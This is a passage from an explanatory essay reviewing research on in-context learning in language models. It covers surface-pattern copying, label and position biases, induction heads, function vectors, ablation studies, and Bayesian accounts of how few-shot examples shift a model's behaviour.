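| Counting letters | 4 | 2 every time | Number of r's in "nontool" | 2 | 0 |

A text predictor has some reason to predict 33 in the first row, since 32 sums rarely come out in counting order by accident. But unlike in the case of the lawyer's client, the answer to the test question doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, so following the pattern is clearly a mistake.

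Wen and colleagues ran these prompts on OLMo 3, a family of open models whose developers release checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training. They compared the probabilities of the two candidate answers directly, so a badly formatted response could not affect the result. On the counting task, the version with 32 billion weights scored 81% after training on 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% at 2.19 trillion and 81.7% at 2.21 trillion. The version with 7 billion weights stayed near 0% on counting letters throughout pretraining.

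The model is very unlikely to have forgotten subtraction and relearned it within 40 billion tokens, and its scores on ordinary few-shot benchmarks were stable over pretraining. It could presumably do the task throughout, but switched between doing the task and following the pattern. A score of zero on this kind of test is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

Wen and colleagues suggest that circuits for copying and for doing the task compete for limited capacity, and that recent training data determines which one wins. They tested the claim about data by continuing to train a checkpoint on data from stretches of the original run that had favoured either copying or doing the task. On the counting task, each selection pushed the model towards the intended behaviour and kept it there, whereas with randomly chosen data the model kept swinging between the two. This was a small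 experiment on one task, but it suggests that developers could influence which behaviour a model defaults to during pretraining.

Another of their tests is more like the Deep Value Benchmark. The example claims are all obviously true or obviously false, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", so truth and plausibility agree. In the test claims, they differ. For example, it is true that a day on Mercury is longer than its year, but it sounds false. Models again switched between following what is true and what sounds true as pretraining went on.

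*Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning* (2024) describes a prompt that asks for the number of vowels in a word, with examples whose answers are 1 and 2. A model with copy bias repeats one of those answers for "Florida", which has three vowels. The paper reports that such errors are common, particularly in smaller models, and that removing a few neurons improves the model's internal representation of the task. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the token that followed it more likely, are a likely source of the copying.

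Large commercial models can also follow a pattern in code when a screenshot contradicts it. *Pattern over Pixels* (Nguyen, Chaparro and Mastropaolo, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex 5.3. Each was given a screenshot of a web page on which one element in a repeated series had a different width or font size. It had to fill in that value in the page's code, where it had been blanked out. The models gave the value shared by the other elements in 70% of the width tests and 80% of the font-size tests, and the correct value in 21% and 8%.

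The repeated elements are not worked examples, so this effect is related to few-shot prompting but not an instance of it. Weak visual perception explains part of the bias, since the bias was stronger when the difference was harder to see. It can't explain all of it, because in one case Sonnet 4.6 worked out a width of about 118%, rounded it to 120%, and then discarded it to match the other elements. More reasoning effort went with less bias, the opposite of what the 50-word rationales did in the Deep Value Benchmark. The tasks and models differ too much to say why.

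### Length, position, order and frequency

Models also pick up features that few people would think of as a rule, apparently including text length. In *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, Schoch and Ji (2025) tested five open models with up to 8 billion weights on seven two-way classification tasks. They took the examples for one label from the shortest texts in a dataset and those for the other label from the longest. Accuracy fell on test items whose length didn't match the examples with the same label, as it would if the models were partly labelling by length.

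The bias generally appeared at about eight examples and grew with more, up to 32. On one dataset, an average length difference of about three words between examples with different labels was enough to cause it. Among the models compared, which had up to 6.7 billion weights, larger ones were not consistently more or less affected. But *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023) reports that larger models are more likely to exploit other shortcuts, even when a shortcut appears in only one example.

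The same effect can also be useful. Schoch and Ji fine-tuned Llama 3 on 200 texts with a length bias, then counteracted that bias by prompting the model with 16 examples that had the opposite one. This is a modest case of examples overriding a bias stored in the weights, since the bias was recent and shallow.

In multiple-choice prompts, a model can pick up the position of the correct answer from the examples. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, wrote questions and answers out of random words and declared one of four options correct. They then moved the correct option to the same position in all five examples and in the test question. Guessing gives 25%, but some of the 13 open models they tested had median scores above 95%. Some models, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS, referred to the earlier answers in their reasoning. Others used the pattern without mentioning it, and a third group, including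 Gemma 3 27B, scored only about 50%. Using the position is a sensible inference, and even a sign of skill, when a model has nothing else to go on, but a model that does this on real questions can score well without working out the answers.

Researchers noticed the effects of order and frequency soon after GPT-3 appeared. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, found that reordering the examples in a sentiment prompt could move GPT-3's accuracy from 54% to 93%. They traced such swings to the model's tendency to favour the most frequent label in the prompt, the most recent label, and words that are common in pretraining text. They corrected for this by measuring the model's label probabilities on an input with no content and adjusting for any imbalance. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, showed that order mattered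 for models of all sizes then available, and that a good order for one model was not necessarily good for another.

These biases still appear in recent studies. *Order Matters* (2025) finds that the order of examples is important and that an order which works everywhere is hard to identify. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varies only the balance of "Yes" and "No" in the examples given to Llama 3.1 8B, which judged whether other models' answers were correct. The balance biased its verdicts, though not equally in both directions. None of these effects reflects a rule that the user intended, so they support the claim that examples pass on surface patterns, but not that examples pass on nothing else.

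### Examples that rule out the surface feature

Testing whether a model can follow the deeper rule, or whichever rule it doesn't favour, requires in-context examples that the two rules would label differently. One favourable review that ends with a full stop and is labelled "positive" eliminates the punctuation rule. In the formula above, P(examples | h₂) falls to zero, or close to it if labels can contain mistakes.

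Si and colleagues replaced half of their 16 examples with ones that fit only the intended feature. When that feature was one that datasets don't normally label, such as length or punctuation, text-davinci-002's average score for it rose from 30.5% to 51.6%, and GPT-3's from 46.9% to 65.5%. The new examples clearly helped, but both models still fell far short of an ideal learner, which would follow the intended feature almost every time. This shortfall is better evidence of a limit than any result from fully ambiguous examples.

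Meaningful label words sometimes changed which feature a model followed more than examples that separated the features did. In one test, the labels could stand either for whether one sentence follows from another or for whether the text came from a government document or from fiction. Text-davinci-002 followed the source of the text in 28.7% of cases by default. This rose to 66.0% with eight examples that separated the two features, and to 95.5% with label words that named the two kinds of source in place of "0" and "1". The model could therefore tell the sources apart, so the low default score reflected a preference. For sentence length, however, meaningful label words didn't help, and separating examples raised the score only from 27.3% to 40.1%.

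Both models date from 2022 or earlier, but the basic point holds for larger recent ones. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compares examples that fit several rules with examples that point to a single rule, using the same test questions and the same number of examples. Models with 30 billion and 235 billion weights were more accurate with the single-rule examples on both tasks tested. This advantage generally grew as the number of examples rose from two to eight, whereas results stayed flat in the Deep Value Benchmark, where extra examples added no information.

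Ashkinaze and colleagues did not test examples that separate the value from the surface feature. Adding a few past choices in which the user accepted infrequent updates to avoid harm would show whether models can infer a value from behaviour when the evidence favours it. Without that test, their benchmark shows only how nine models generalised from an ambiguous record of choices.

Training can change whether a network relies on surface features. *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2024) trains networks specifically to learn from examples in their input. With the conventional training method, the networks were misled by features that only happened to correlate with the label. After training on many artificial tasks, each with a different misleading feature, they ignored such features even in new tasks, provided that the new data came from a similar process. These networks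 were not general-purpose language models, but the result shows that learning from a prompt doesn't require relying on surface features.

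## What the examples do inside the network

Two processes could produce the same answer to a few-shot prompt. A model might write "negative" after the fourth film review because that word followed "Sentiment:" earlier in the prompt, or because the examples led it to judge the review's sentiment. Comparing prompts and answers gives only indirect evidence of which process the model used, so researchers also read and alter its internal activations.

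Nearly all the models discussed here are transformers. A transformer passes its input through a stack of layers and keeps a vector, the hidden state, for every token. Each layer adds something to that vector. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the hidden state of the last token after layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + m_ℓ + Σⱼ a_ℓⱼ

where a_ℓⱼ is the output of attention head j, and m_ℓ is the output of a small network that works on one position at a time. Only attention heads move information between positions, so anything the examples contribute to the answer has to pass through them. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state into a score for every possible next token, called a logit. A higher logit means a higher probability.

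A head computes a query q, a key k and a value v at each position. Leaving out scaling constants, its output at position i is

Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, with αᵢⱼ proportional to exp(qᵢ · kⱼ)

The weights α add up to 1. A head "attends" to a position when it gives that position a large weight.

### An induction head, step by step

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied heads that predict whatever came next the last time. One of their test texts was the opening of *Harry Potter*, so suppose the input is "The Dursleys slept. The D", split into these tokens:

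| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | The | D | urs | leys | slept | . | The | D |

The next token should be "urs". Two heads in different layers find it together:

1. **Match.** In an earlier layer, a "previous-token head" writes into each position which token came before it. Position 3 now holds "urs" and also the information that "D" preceded it. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query from the current token, "D", and position 3 has the matching key.
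2. **Attend.** The induction head therefore gives most of its weight to position 3.
3. **Copy.** The value at position 3 encodes "urs", and the head's output raises the logit of "urs".

The model appends "urs", and the same steps then produce "leys". These steps don't depend on what the tokens mean. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where it must attend to the token that followed the current one last time and make that token more likely.

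"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this gain jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (units of log-probability) early in training, and induction heads formed in the same window. With a gain of 0.4 nats, the model gives the right token about 1.5 times the probability. Some predictions got worse. At the first mention of "Mrs Potter", the models now expected "Dursley", which had followed "Mrs" both times before.

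One-layer models never showed the jump, as we would expect if it requires two heads in sequence. When Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that a key could include the previous token, one-layer models showed it too. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analysed a simplified two-layer model and found that the time until an induction head appears grows with the square of the input length.

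In the film prompt, "Sentiment:" appears three times before the last line, followed by "positive", "negative" and "positive". An attention head that matches only the preceding text would attend to all three labels and raise the probability of both words, regardless of the review being classified. This could explain why examples set the permitted answers and why models lean towards the most frequent label.

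Olsson and colleagues proposed that larger models have induction heads that match similar text as well as identical text. They tested a model with 13 billion weights on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2". Each line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, and the digit depends on the combination. One head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same combination, often skipping lines that shared a word but had a different combination. The same head also copied random sequences. From this and other evidence, they argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models, though they called the evidence "preliminary and indirect" and had removed heads only from small models.

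### Function vectors

Two groups independently found a different mechanism in 2023. When a model reads several examples of a task, it forms a vector that represents the task, and researchers can move that vector to another prompt. Todd and colleagues call it a function vector and extract it in four steps:

1. They collect prompts with ten examples of a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and keep those the model answers correctly. For every head, they average its output at the last token.
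2. They shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompts no longer show the task, and run the model again. They then replace one head's output with its average from step 1 and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
3. They repeat this for every head and many tasks, and select the heads with the largest average effect. In GPT-J, they selected 10 of 448 heads.
4. They add up the average outputs of the selected heads for one task. The sum is that task's function vector.

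To insert the vector, they give the model a new word with no examples and add the vector to the hidden state of the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. Averaged over six tasks, including opposites, capitals and French translation, accuracy changed as follows:

| Model | No examples | Same, with vector | Shuffled examples | Same, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion weights) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
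| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The test included only questions that the model could answer with ten proper examples, so these figures are shares of its few-shot ability. Shuffled examples still helped a good deal without the vector, presumably because they show the format and the kind of answer. The vector worked better with shuffled examples than with none, so it doesn't carry everything that a prompt supplies.

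The vector also works in ordinary sentences. GPT-J almost never continued 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means' with the opposite of x, but with the antonym vector it did so 67.7% of the time. With the translation vector, it continued 'The word "daily" means' with "tous les jours", even though the prompt contained no French.

A function vector seems to do more than make likely answers, such as the names of capitals, more probable. Todd and colleagues compared the original vector with a substitute built to favour the same 100 top tokens. For opposites, the original scored 48.2% and the substitute 4.8%. For capitals the gap was smaller, 83.2% against 58.1%, so favouring likely answers may explain much of the vector's effect on that task. The vectors also lost most of their effect when inserted in late layers. This suggests that a function vector triggers a computation in the layers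 after it and does not contain the answer itself.

Some vectors can be combined. Todd and colleagues took the vector for "give the capital of the first country in a list", added the one for "copy the last item" and subtracted the one for "copy the first item". GPT-J then gave the capital of the last country 60% of the time, compared with 32% when it had ten examples of that task. The same arithmetic failed for translation, where GPT-J scored 6% with the combined vector and 45% with examples.

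Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used a simpler method. They ended a few-shot prompt with a dummy question, so that the vector could not depend on the real one, and took the whole hidden state from a middle layer at the end of the prompt. They then ran the model on the real question alone, replacing its hidden state at the same point with this vector. Across 18 tasks, this preserved about 80 to 90% of few-shot accuracy, while the same models reached only 10 to 20% of it without examples.

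Their second experiment gave the model examples of one task, such as giving the last item of a list, and inserted a vector from another, such as giving the first. The model did the vector's task 78% of the time for that pair, and 95% when the examples put verbs in the past tense and the vector came from a task that puts them in the "-ing" form. So the task is largely fixed by the middle layers, and the examples matter much less after that.

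### How single examples add up

Neither of the 2023 papers explains how several examples combine into one vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectured that the vector is a weighted sum of contributions from the examples, and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, tested this idea directly, mainly on Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights. They blocked the last token's attention to all examples but one and recorded the resulting vector vᵢ, then did the same for each of the other examples. They then fitted

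v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

to the vector v from the full prompt. The weights w were the same for a whole batch of prompts, so the fit could not adjust them to each one. The sum pointed in nearly the same direction as the real vector (the average cosine similarity was at least 0.925, where 1 is identical) and explained at least 87.5% of its variation. Inserted into prompts without examples, it also had most of the real vector's effect.

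The examples don't contribute equally. In ordinary prompts, the function-vector heads attended more to later examples, which could help explain why models follow the most recent labels when a prompt switches rules halfway. The heads also attended more to examples that identify the task. In a past-tense prompt, for instance, "go → went" identifies the task better than "put → put", which also fits "repeat the word".

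Wang and colleagues built prompts in which three of ten examples were unambiguous. In the intact model, the function-vector heads gave those three 61% of the attention that went to examples. Blocking the exchange of information between examples lowered that figure to 32%, close to the three examples' share of the prompt. So the earlier layers compare the examples with each other, and the function-vector heads then give more weight to the unambiguous ones.

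In most of the ambiguous tasks, the heads' preference for certain examples came from the examples themselves rather than the new question. Replacing the examples changed which ones the heads attended to most, while replacing the question mainly lowered the total attention to the examples. An induction head, by contrast, attends to whatever resembles the current text.

Additivity may also explain why random labels often do little harm, since inconsistent signals from individual examples would partly cancel in the sum. Wang and colleagues offer this only as a possible interpretation. Their tasks were simple word mappings, mostly with three to ten examples. The sum also describes only how the vector forms, and later layers can still combine the vector with other information in more complicated ways.

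### Which heads carry few-shot accuracy

Researchers compare the two mechanisms by ablation, which means disabling some heads and measuring how much worse the model performs. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, did this in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They scored every head as an induction head and as a function-vector head, then replaced each top-scoring head's output with that head's average output. Each prompt contained ten examples of the task.

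In Yin and Steinhardt's first experiment, removing either induction heads or function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, and removing function-vector heads had the larger effect. But a head's induction and function-vector scores are correlated. The top 2% of heads by one score were rarely in the top 2% by the other, but they typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on it. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the experiment, removing induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads now reduced accuracy no more than removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still reduced it substantially, and the difference between the two effects grew with model size.

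Much of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues comes from the papers measuring different things. When Yin and Steinhardt used the older measure, the improvement in prediction between the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more in most of the larger models. Ordinary text repeats names and phrases, so copying helps predict it, but a prompt for opposites requires a word that may not appear in the examples.

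Induction heads and function-vector heads may still be related. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, but no function-vector head became an induction head. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when induction heads appeared, well before function-vector heads did. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that the simpler mechanism helps a model learn the more complex one.

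Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, asked whether strengthening induction heads would improve few-shot performance. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, and added short snippets of random tokens, each followed by an exact copy, to some of the training data. Other models were trained on snippets with the copy reversed, or on a mix of both kinds. All of these models used the same total computation as models trained only on natural text. Few-shot scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed, and on simple word tasks the largest model did best when trained on natural text alone.

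They conclude that a mechanism can become more visible without becoming more useful. They say in the abstract that the snippets reliably increased induction activity, but this was true only of the two smaller models. In the largest model, natural text produced the stronger early induction heads, so that result isn't evidence that extra induction fails to help. The benchmark averages were also only 22 to 24%, perhaps too low to reveal a benefit.

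Their ablations of the largest models are more informative. The table gives the relative change in accuracy on the word tasks:

| Training data | Top induction heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | −19.5% | −4.0% |
| With repeated snippets | −14.5% | −2.6% |
| With reversed snippets | −12.9% | +0.7% |
| With both kinds | −8.7% | −4.0% |

Removing induction heads clearly hurt performance, which appears to contradict Yin and Steinhardt. But Sabry and Belz did not exclude heads that also had high function-vector scores, and removing those heads may explain the loss. The results are also noisy, since removing random heads raised accuracy by 17% in the smallest model trained on natural text.

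### What an ablation can prove

If ablating certain attention heads lowers accuracy on a task but a fair control does not, the rest of the network depended on those heads for that task. This doesn't show what the heads compute or whether they would be enough on their own. Inserting a function vector complements ablation by showing that a signal is sufficient to trigger a task without the examples.

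Yin and Steinhardt found induction heads nearly dispensable for few-shot word tasks, but that result does not extend to all inputs. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment on sequences of artificial tokens, where the model could learn what comes next only from the sequence itself. Removing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to chance, while removing as many random heads made little difference.

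If accuracy does not fall when heads are removed, the intact model may still have used them, since other heads can do the same job in their absence. A drop in accuracy may be partly due to the removal method, because setting a head's output to zero can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. Replacing the output with its average reduces this problem, and Yin and Steinhardt got similar results with both methods.

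### Rules over arbitrary tokens

Literal copying fails on some patterns that people find easy. Suppose a prompt contains "stone, lamp, stone", then "river, cup, river", then "cloud, fork". The next word should be "cloud", but "fork" has not appeared before, so an ordinary induction head has no earlier match to copy from.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied this rule, ABA, and a second one, ABB, in Llama 3 with 70 billion weights. The model was right 95% of the time after two examples made of random words. They found three groups of heads, which work in sequence:

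- In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" mark each word by its role, so that "stone" and "river" both count as A.
- In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" predict the next role from the sequence of roles in the examples.
- In late layers, "retrieval heads" find the word that has this role in the current line, "cloud", and raise its probability.

To separate roles from words, the researchers wrote pairs of prompts in which the same word ended an example but had role A in one prompt and role B in the other. Copying the outputs of symbolic induction heads from one prompt to the other moved the model's answer towards the word with the other role. Removing the top-scoring heads in any of the three groups quickly brought the probability of the correct answer close to zero. When the researchers removed low-scoring heads from the same layers as a control, the probability fell that far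 only after nearly all heads were gone.

Heads' scores for symbolic induction correlated strongly with their scores for function vectors (0.82), but only weakly with their scores for ordinary induction (0.13). Yang and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads are essentially the same heads. If so, a function vector can encode a rule about roles as well as identify a familiar task. The evidence comes from two very simple rules in one model. The heads' outputs also still contained some information about the particular words, so the abstraction is only approximate.

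### False examples

When every example has a wrong label, accuracy falls, and the drop occurs in a particular part of the network. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave 11 models prompts with systematically swapped labels. To see which answer scores highest at each layer, they used the logit lens, which takes the model's last step, where hidden states are turned into token scores, and applies it to the hidden states of earlier layers.

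Up to a certain layer, a model's accuracy was about the same with correct and false examples. In GPT-J, it diverged around layer 14 of 28. From there, correct examples kept improving accuracy, while false ones lowered it. Halawi and colleagues call this "overthinking", because stopping early would have given a better answer. It also occurred in the instruction-tuned models they tested. These are average accuracies with false examples over 14 datasets:

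| Model | Full model | Without late layers | Without late attention heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 46.1% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 47.6% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 44.4% |

The effect is large in GPT-J, where removing only the late attention heads helped as much as removing the whole late layers. In GPT-NeoX, the effect is within the margin of error. GPT-J scored 65.5% with correct examples, so its middle layers favoured the right answer more often than its last layer did, but far from always.

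Halawi and colleagues traced part of the drop to attention heads they call false induction heads. In a toy task, the prompt labelled vegetables as "sport". When the new word was "beet", these heads attended to the labels after "tomato", "garlic" and "kale" and raised the probability of "sport". Removing five of them from GPT-J, about 1% of its heads, reduced the gap in accuracy between correct and false examples by 38.9% on average. Removing five random heads barely helped. The researchers chose the five false induction heads using only the toy task, but the effect carried over to real datasets. Most of the gap remained, so other parts of the network must contribute, unless setting the heads to zero did damage that hid some of the benefit.

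The head does more than repeat labels blindly, because to attend to "kale" and ignore labels for animals, it has to use the fact that beet is also a vegetable. The labels are false, but they follow a consistent rule, which the head helps the model apply. When Halawi and colleagues replaced the labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" for film reviews, the middle layers no longer did better than chance. The early advantage therefore depended on the labels' usual meanings, and the late heads brought in the pairing from the examples. These results roughly locate the conflict between semantic priors and reversed labels, at least in these older models.

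### What "pattern imitation" means mechanically

Examples in a prompt can lead a model to copy text literally or to select a task, and the claim that they only make it imitate patterns does not distinguish the two. In literal copying, a token becomes more likely because it followed the same text earlier. For example, if "Mrs Dursley" has already appeared, the model is more likely to predict "Dursley" after the next "Mrs". In task selection, attention heads combine evidence from the examples into a signal that triggers a computation the model can already perform. If the examples pair words with their opposites, the model can then give the opposite of a new word, even if that answer never appeared in the prompt.

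Copying is surface imitation only when a superficial match guides it, and task selection is not surface imitation. The two processes rely largely on different heads in models above a billion weights, and few-shot accuracy on word tasks depends mainly on task selection. They can still work together on one answer. The retrieval heads in Llama 3 copy a word from the prompt, but an abstract rule determines which word. The false induction heads in GPT-J copy a label based on the input's category.

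The function-vector experiments used tasks that the models had learned in pretraining, so they don't show how a model might acquire a new ability. Hendel and colleagues studied only single-token answers, and they note that more complex tasks may need more than one vector.

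## Two theories of learning from a prompt

Researchers have proposed two general theories to explain how far a model's answers should shift after three examples or three hundred, which we can't work out from induction heads and function vectors. In the first, the model uses the examples as evidence about what kind of text it is reading and adjusts its probabilities by Bayes' rule. In the second, processing the examples amounts to brief training inside the network. The theories differ on whether examples can teach a model something that pretraining did not.

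### Examples as evidence

Xie and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that ordinary documents are consistent. A short biography, for example, usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict such a text well, a model has to work out from the first lines what sort of document it is. Xie and colleagues call this hidden property a concept, which could be a task, a topic or a type of speaker.

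Their example prompt has the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". Hardly any real document reads like this, but the lines are much likelier under a concept that links names to nationalities than under most others. GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. In general,

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

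The model averages the predictions of all the concepts it has learned, weighting each prediction by the concept's probability given the prompt. More examples shift the weights towards the concept that fits them best.

The calculation is simpler with only two candidates, an alternative behaviour c and the usual one c′. If the examples x₁ to xₙ are independent once we know the behaviour, then

log [P(c | x₁…xₙ) / P(c′ | x₁…xₙ)] = log [P(c) / P(c′)] + Σᵢ log [P(xᵢ | c) / P(xᵢ | c′)]

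The first term on the right is the prior log-odds, before any examples. Each example then adds its own log-likelihood ratio.

Suppose the alternative behaviour has a prior probability of 0.001, and each example is four times likelier under it than under the usual behaviour. Every example multiplies the odds by four. The last column shows the same calculation with a prior of one in a billion:

| Examples | Probability, prior 0.001 | Probability, prior one in a billion |
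|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.000000001 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.00000006 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.000001 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.000004 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 15 | over 0.999 | 0.52 |

If the alternative starts out a million times less likely, the crossing comes after about fifteen examples instead of about five. The change is also sudden, so someone who tested the model with ten examples under the smaller prior would see almost no effect and might conclude that examples can't produce the behaviour.

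The formula fits several of the earlier results, including that random labels have little effect and that extra examples don't help when two rules fit them equally well. Gao and Gao's split between the influence of the examples and that of word meanings has the same additive form.

If models followed this formula exactly, enough examples could override any tendency, as long as the examples fit in the prompt and the model initially gave the alternative a probability above zero.

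### A proof and an artificial language

A few-shot prompt differs from ordinary text, where a biography doesn't normally jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues prove that a model can still identify the right concept as examples accumulate, as long as the information in each example outweighs the confusion from these jumps. The proof assumes the model has learned the distribution of its pretraining text perfectly, and that this text included the concept behind the prompt.

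Longer examples carry more information, in their inputs as well as their labels. This agrees with Min and colleagues' finding that unrelated example inputs generally hurt performance more than random labels did.

Xie and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial language with five concepts. Each concept was a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between hidden states and produces a token from each. The researchers trained small networks on 1,000 documents and gave them prompts with up to 64 examples. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, but not in networks trained on a single concept or on text with random transitions between tokens.

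Their most important result is that in-context learning failed on five concepts that were absent from the training text. We would expect this if a learner can only choose among concepts it already has.

The experiment also reproduced two known oddities of few-shot prompting. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40%, and in some settings a few examples were worse than none, as with GPT-3 on LAMBADA. The theory doesn't cover some of the other results. A transformer with 16 layers did better than one with 12 (85% against 81%), although both predicted ordinary text from the language equally well. LSTMs, an older type of network without attention heads, reached 96%. So induction heads can't be necessary for this kind of learning in general, even if transformers rely on them.

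*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) compares a transformer's predictions with the exact Bayesian answers, which researchers can calculate for simple problems. The transformer was trained on two families of regression tasks, which require predicting a number from other numbers. On 1,000 test prompts, the squared difference between its predictions and the Bayesian answers was below 0.01. A transformer can therefore learn to approximate Bayesian inference, at least when it is trained only on such tasks.

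### A scaling law from Bayes' rule

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned the theory into a curve that they could fit to real models. It gives the expected probability of the next correct answer after n examples:

p = [(P⁺)^(Kn+1) ρ⁺ + (P⁻)^(Kn+1) ρ⁻] / [(P⁺)^(Kn) ρ⁺ + (P⁻)^(Kn) ρ⁻]

Here ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are the prior probabilities of the task shown in the examples and of the alternatives. P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities of each example under the task and under the alternatives. K measures how much the model learns from one example, which may be more for a long or informative example than for a short one.

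The equation looks worse than it is. If w is the probability of the task after n examples, it simplifies to

p = w P⁺ + (1 − w) P⁻

The worked example is the case where P⁺ = 0.8, P⁻ = 0.2, K = 1 and the prior is 0.001. After five examples, w is 0.51 and p is 0.50, and p levels off at 0.8 as more are added. If K were 0.5, the same rise would take twice as many examples.

Because p can't rise above P⁺, the law allows for the plateau that Kossen and colleagues found with reversed labels. A model could assign a probability near 1 to the labels being reversed and still apply the reversed rule unreliably. But the law is also harder to refute, because it would fit a plateau at almost any height.

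Arora and colleagues compared their law with three curves that have no basis in Bayes' rule. They used small models trained on the artificial language from 2021, and seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion weights. The table gives the typical error as a fraction of the average probability, so lower is better:

| Curve | Artificial language, all points | Artificial language, predicted from first 5% | Real models |
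|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.163 |
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| Logistic | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.160 |

On the artificial language, the Bayesian law was clearly best at predicting the rest of a curve from its beginning, but on real models the four laws were nearly tied, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues therefore say their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but don't prove it. The main advantage of their law is that its terms have a meaning. For example, the fitted priors for the artificial language's five concepts were roughly equal, as they should have been, because the concepts were equally common in the training text.

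They then used the law to study what post-training changes. When they fine-tuned the small models on one of the five concepts, a modest amount of training sharply lowered the priors of the other four but left the per-example probabilities mostly intact. Larger models needed more training before the other concepts stopped returning as examples were added. The pattern was similar in the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. Post-training had lowered the prior of the behaviour it was meant to suppress, but the behaviour could still return, because its probability climbed towards its ceiling as examples accumulated.

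Arora and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning changes only a model's priors, not its knowledge of tasks. In the worked example, this would be like lowering the prior from one in a thousand to one in a billion, so the user would need ten more examples.

That conclusion is plausible for the Llama model, but I wouldn't extend it to all post-training. Nobody can observe the prior directly, so it has to be estimated by fitting a curve, and several different curves fit. The paper's experiment with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, also gave a different result. DPO lowered the per-example probabilities, even for the concept it was meant to favour, and all four curves fitted worse as training went on.

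### Evidence that grows more slowly

In the worked example, the tenth example counts as much as the first. Real models seem to get less from later examples. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, therefore write the log-odds after N examples as

log-odds = b + γN^(1−α)

where b is the prior log-odds, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α is how quickly its value declines. The alternative becomes more likely than the usual behaviour at

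N* = (−b / γ)^(1/(1−α))

The discount matters a lot for unlikely behaviours. With α = 0, this formula gives the earlier crossings at about 5 and 15 examples. With α = 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, they move to about 25 and 224. An improbable behaviour then needs so many examples that it is hard to produce in practice, though still not impossible.

Bigelow and colleagues also modelled the effect of steering vectors, which are added to a language model's activations at run time to push its behaviour in one direction. They treat a vector of strength m as adding a fixed amount a·m to the log-odds, as if it had changed the prior. Steering towards a behaviour should then reduce the number of examples needed to produce it, and steering away should increase that number.

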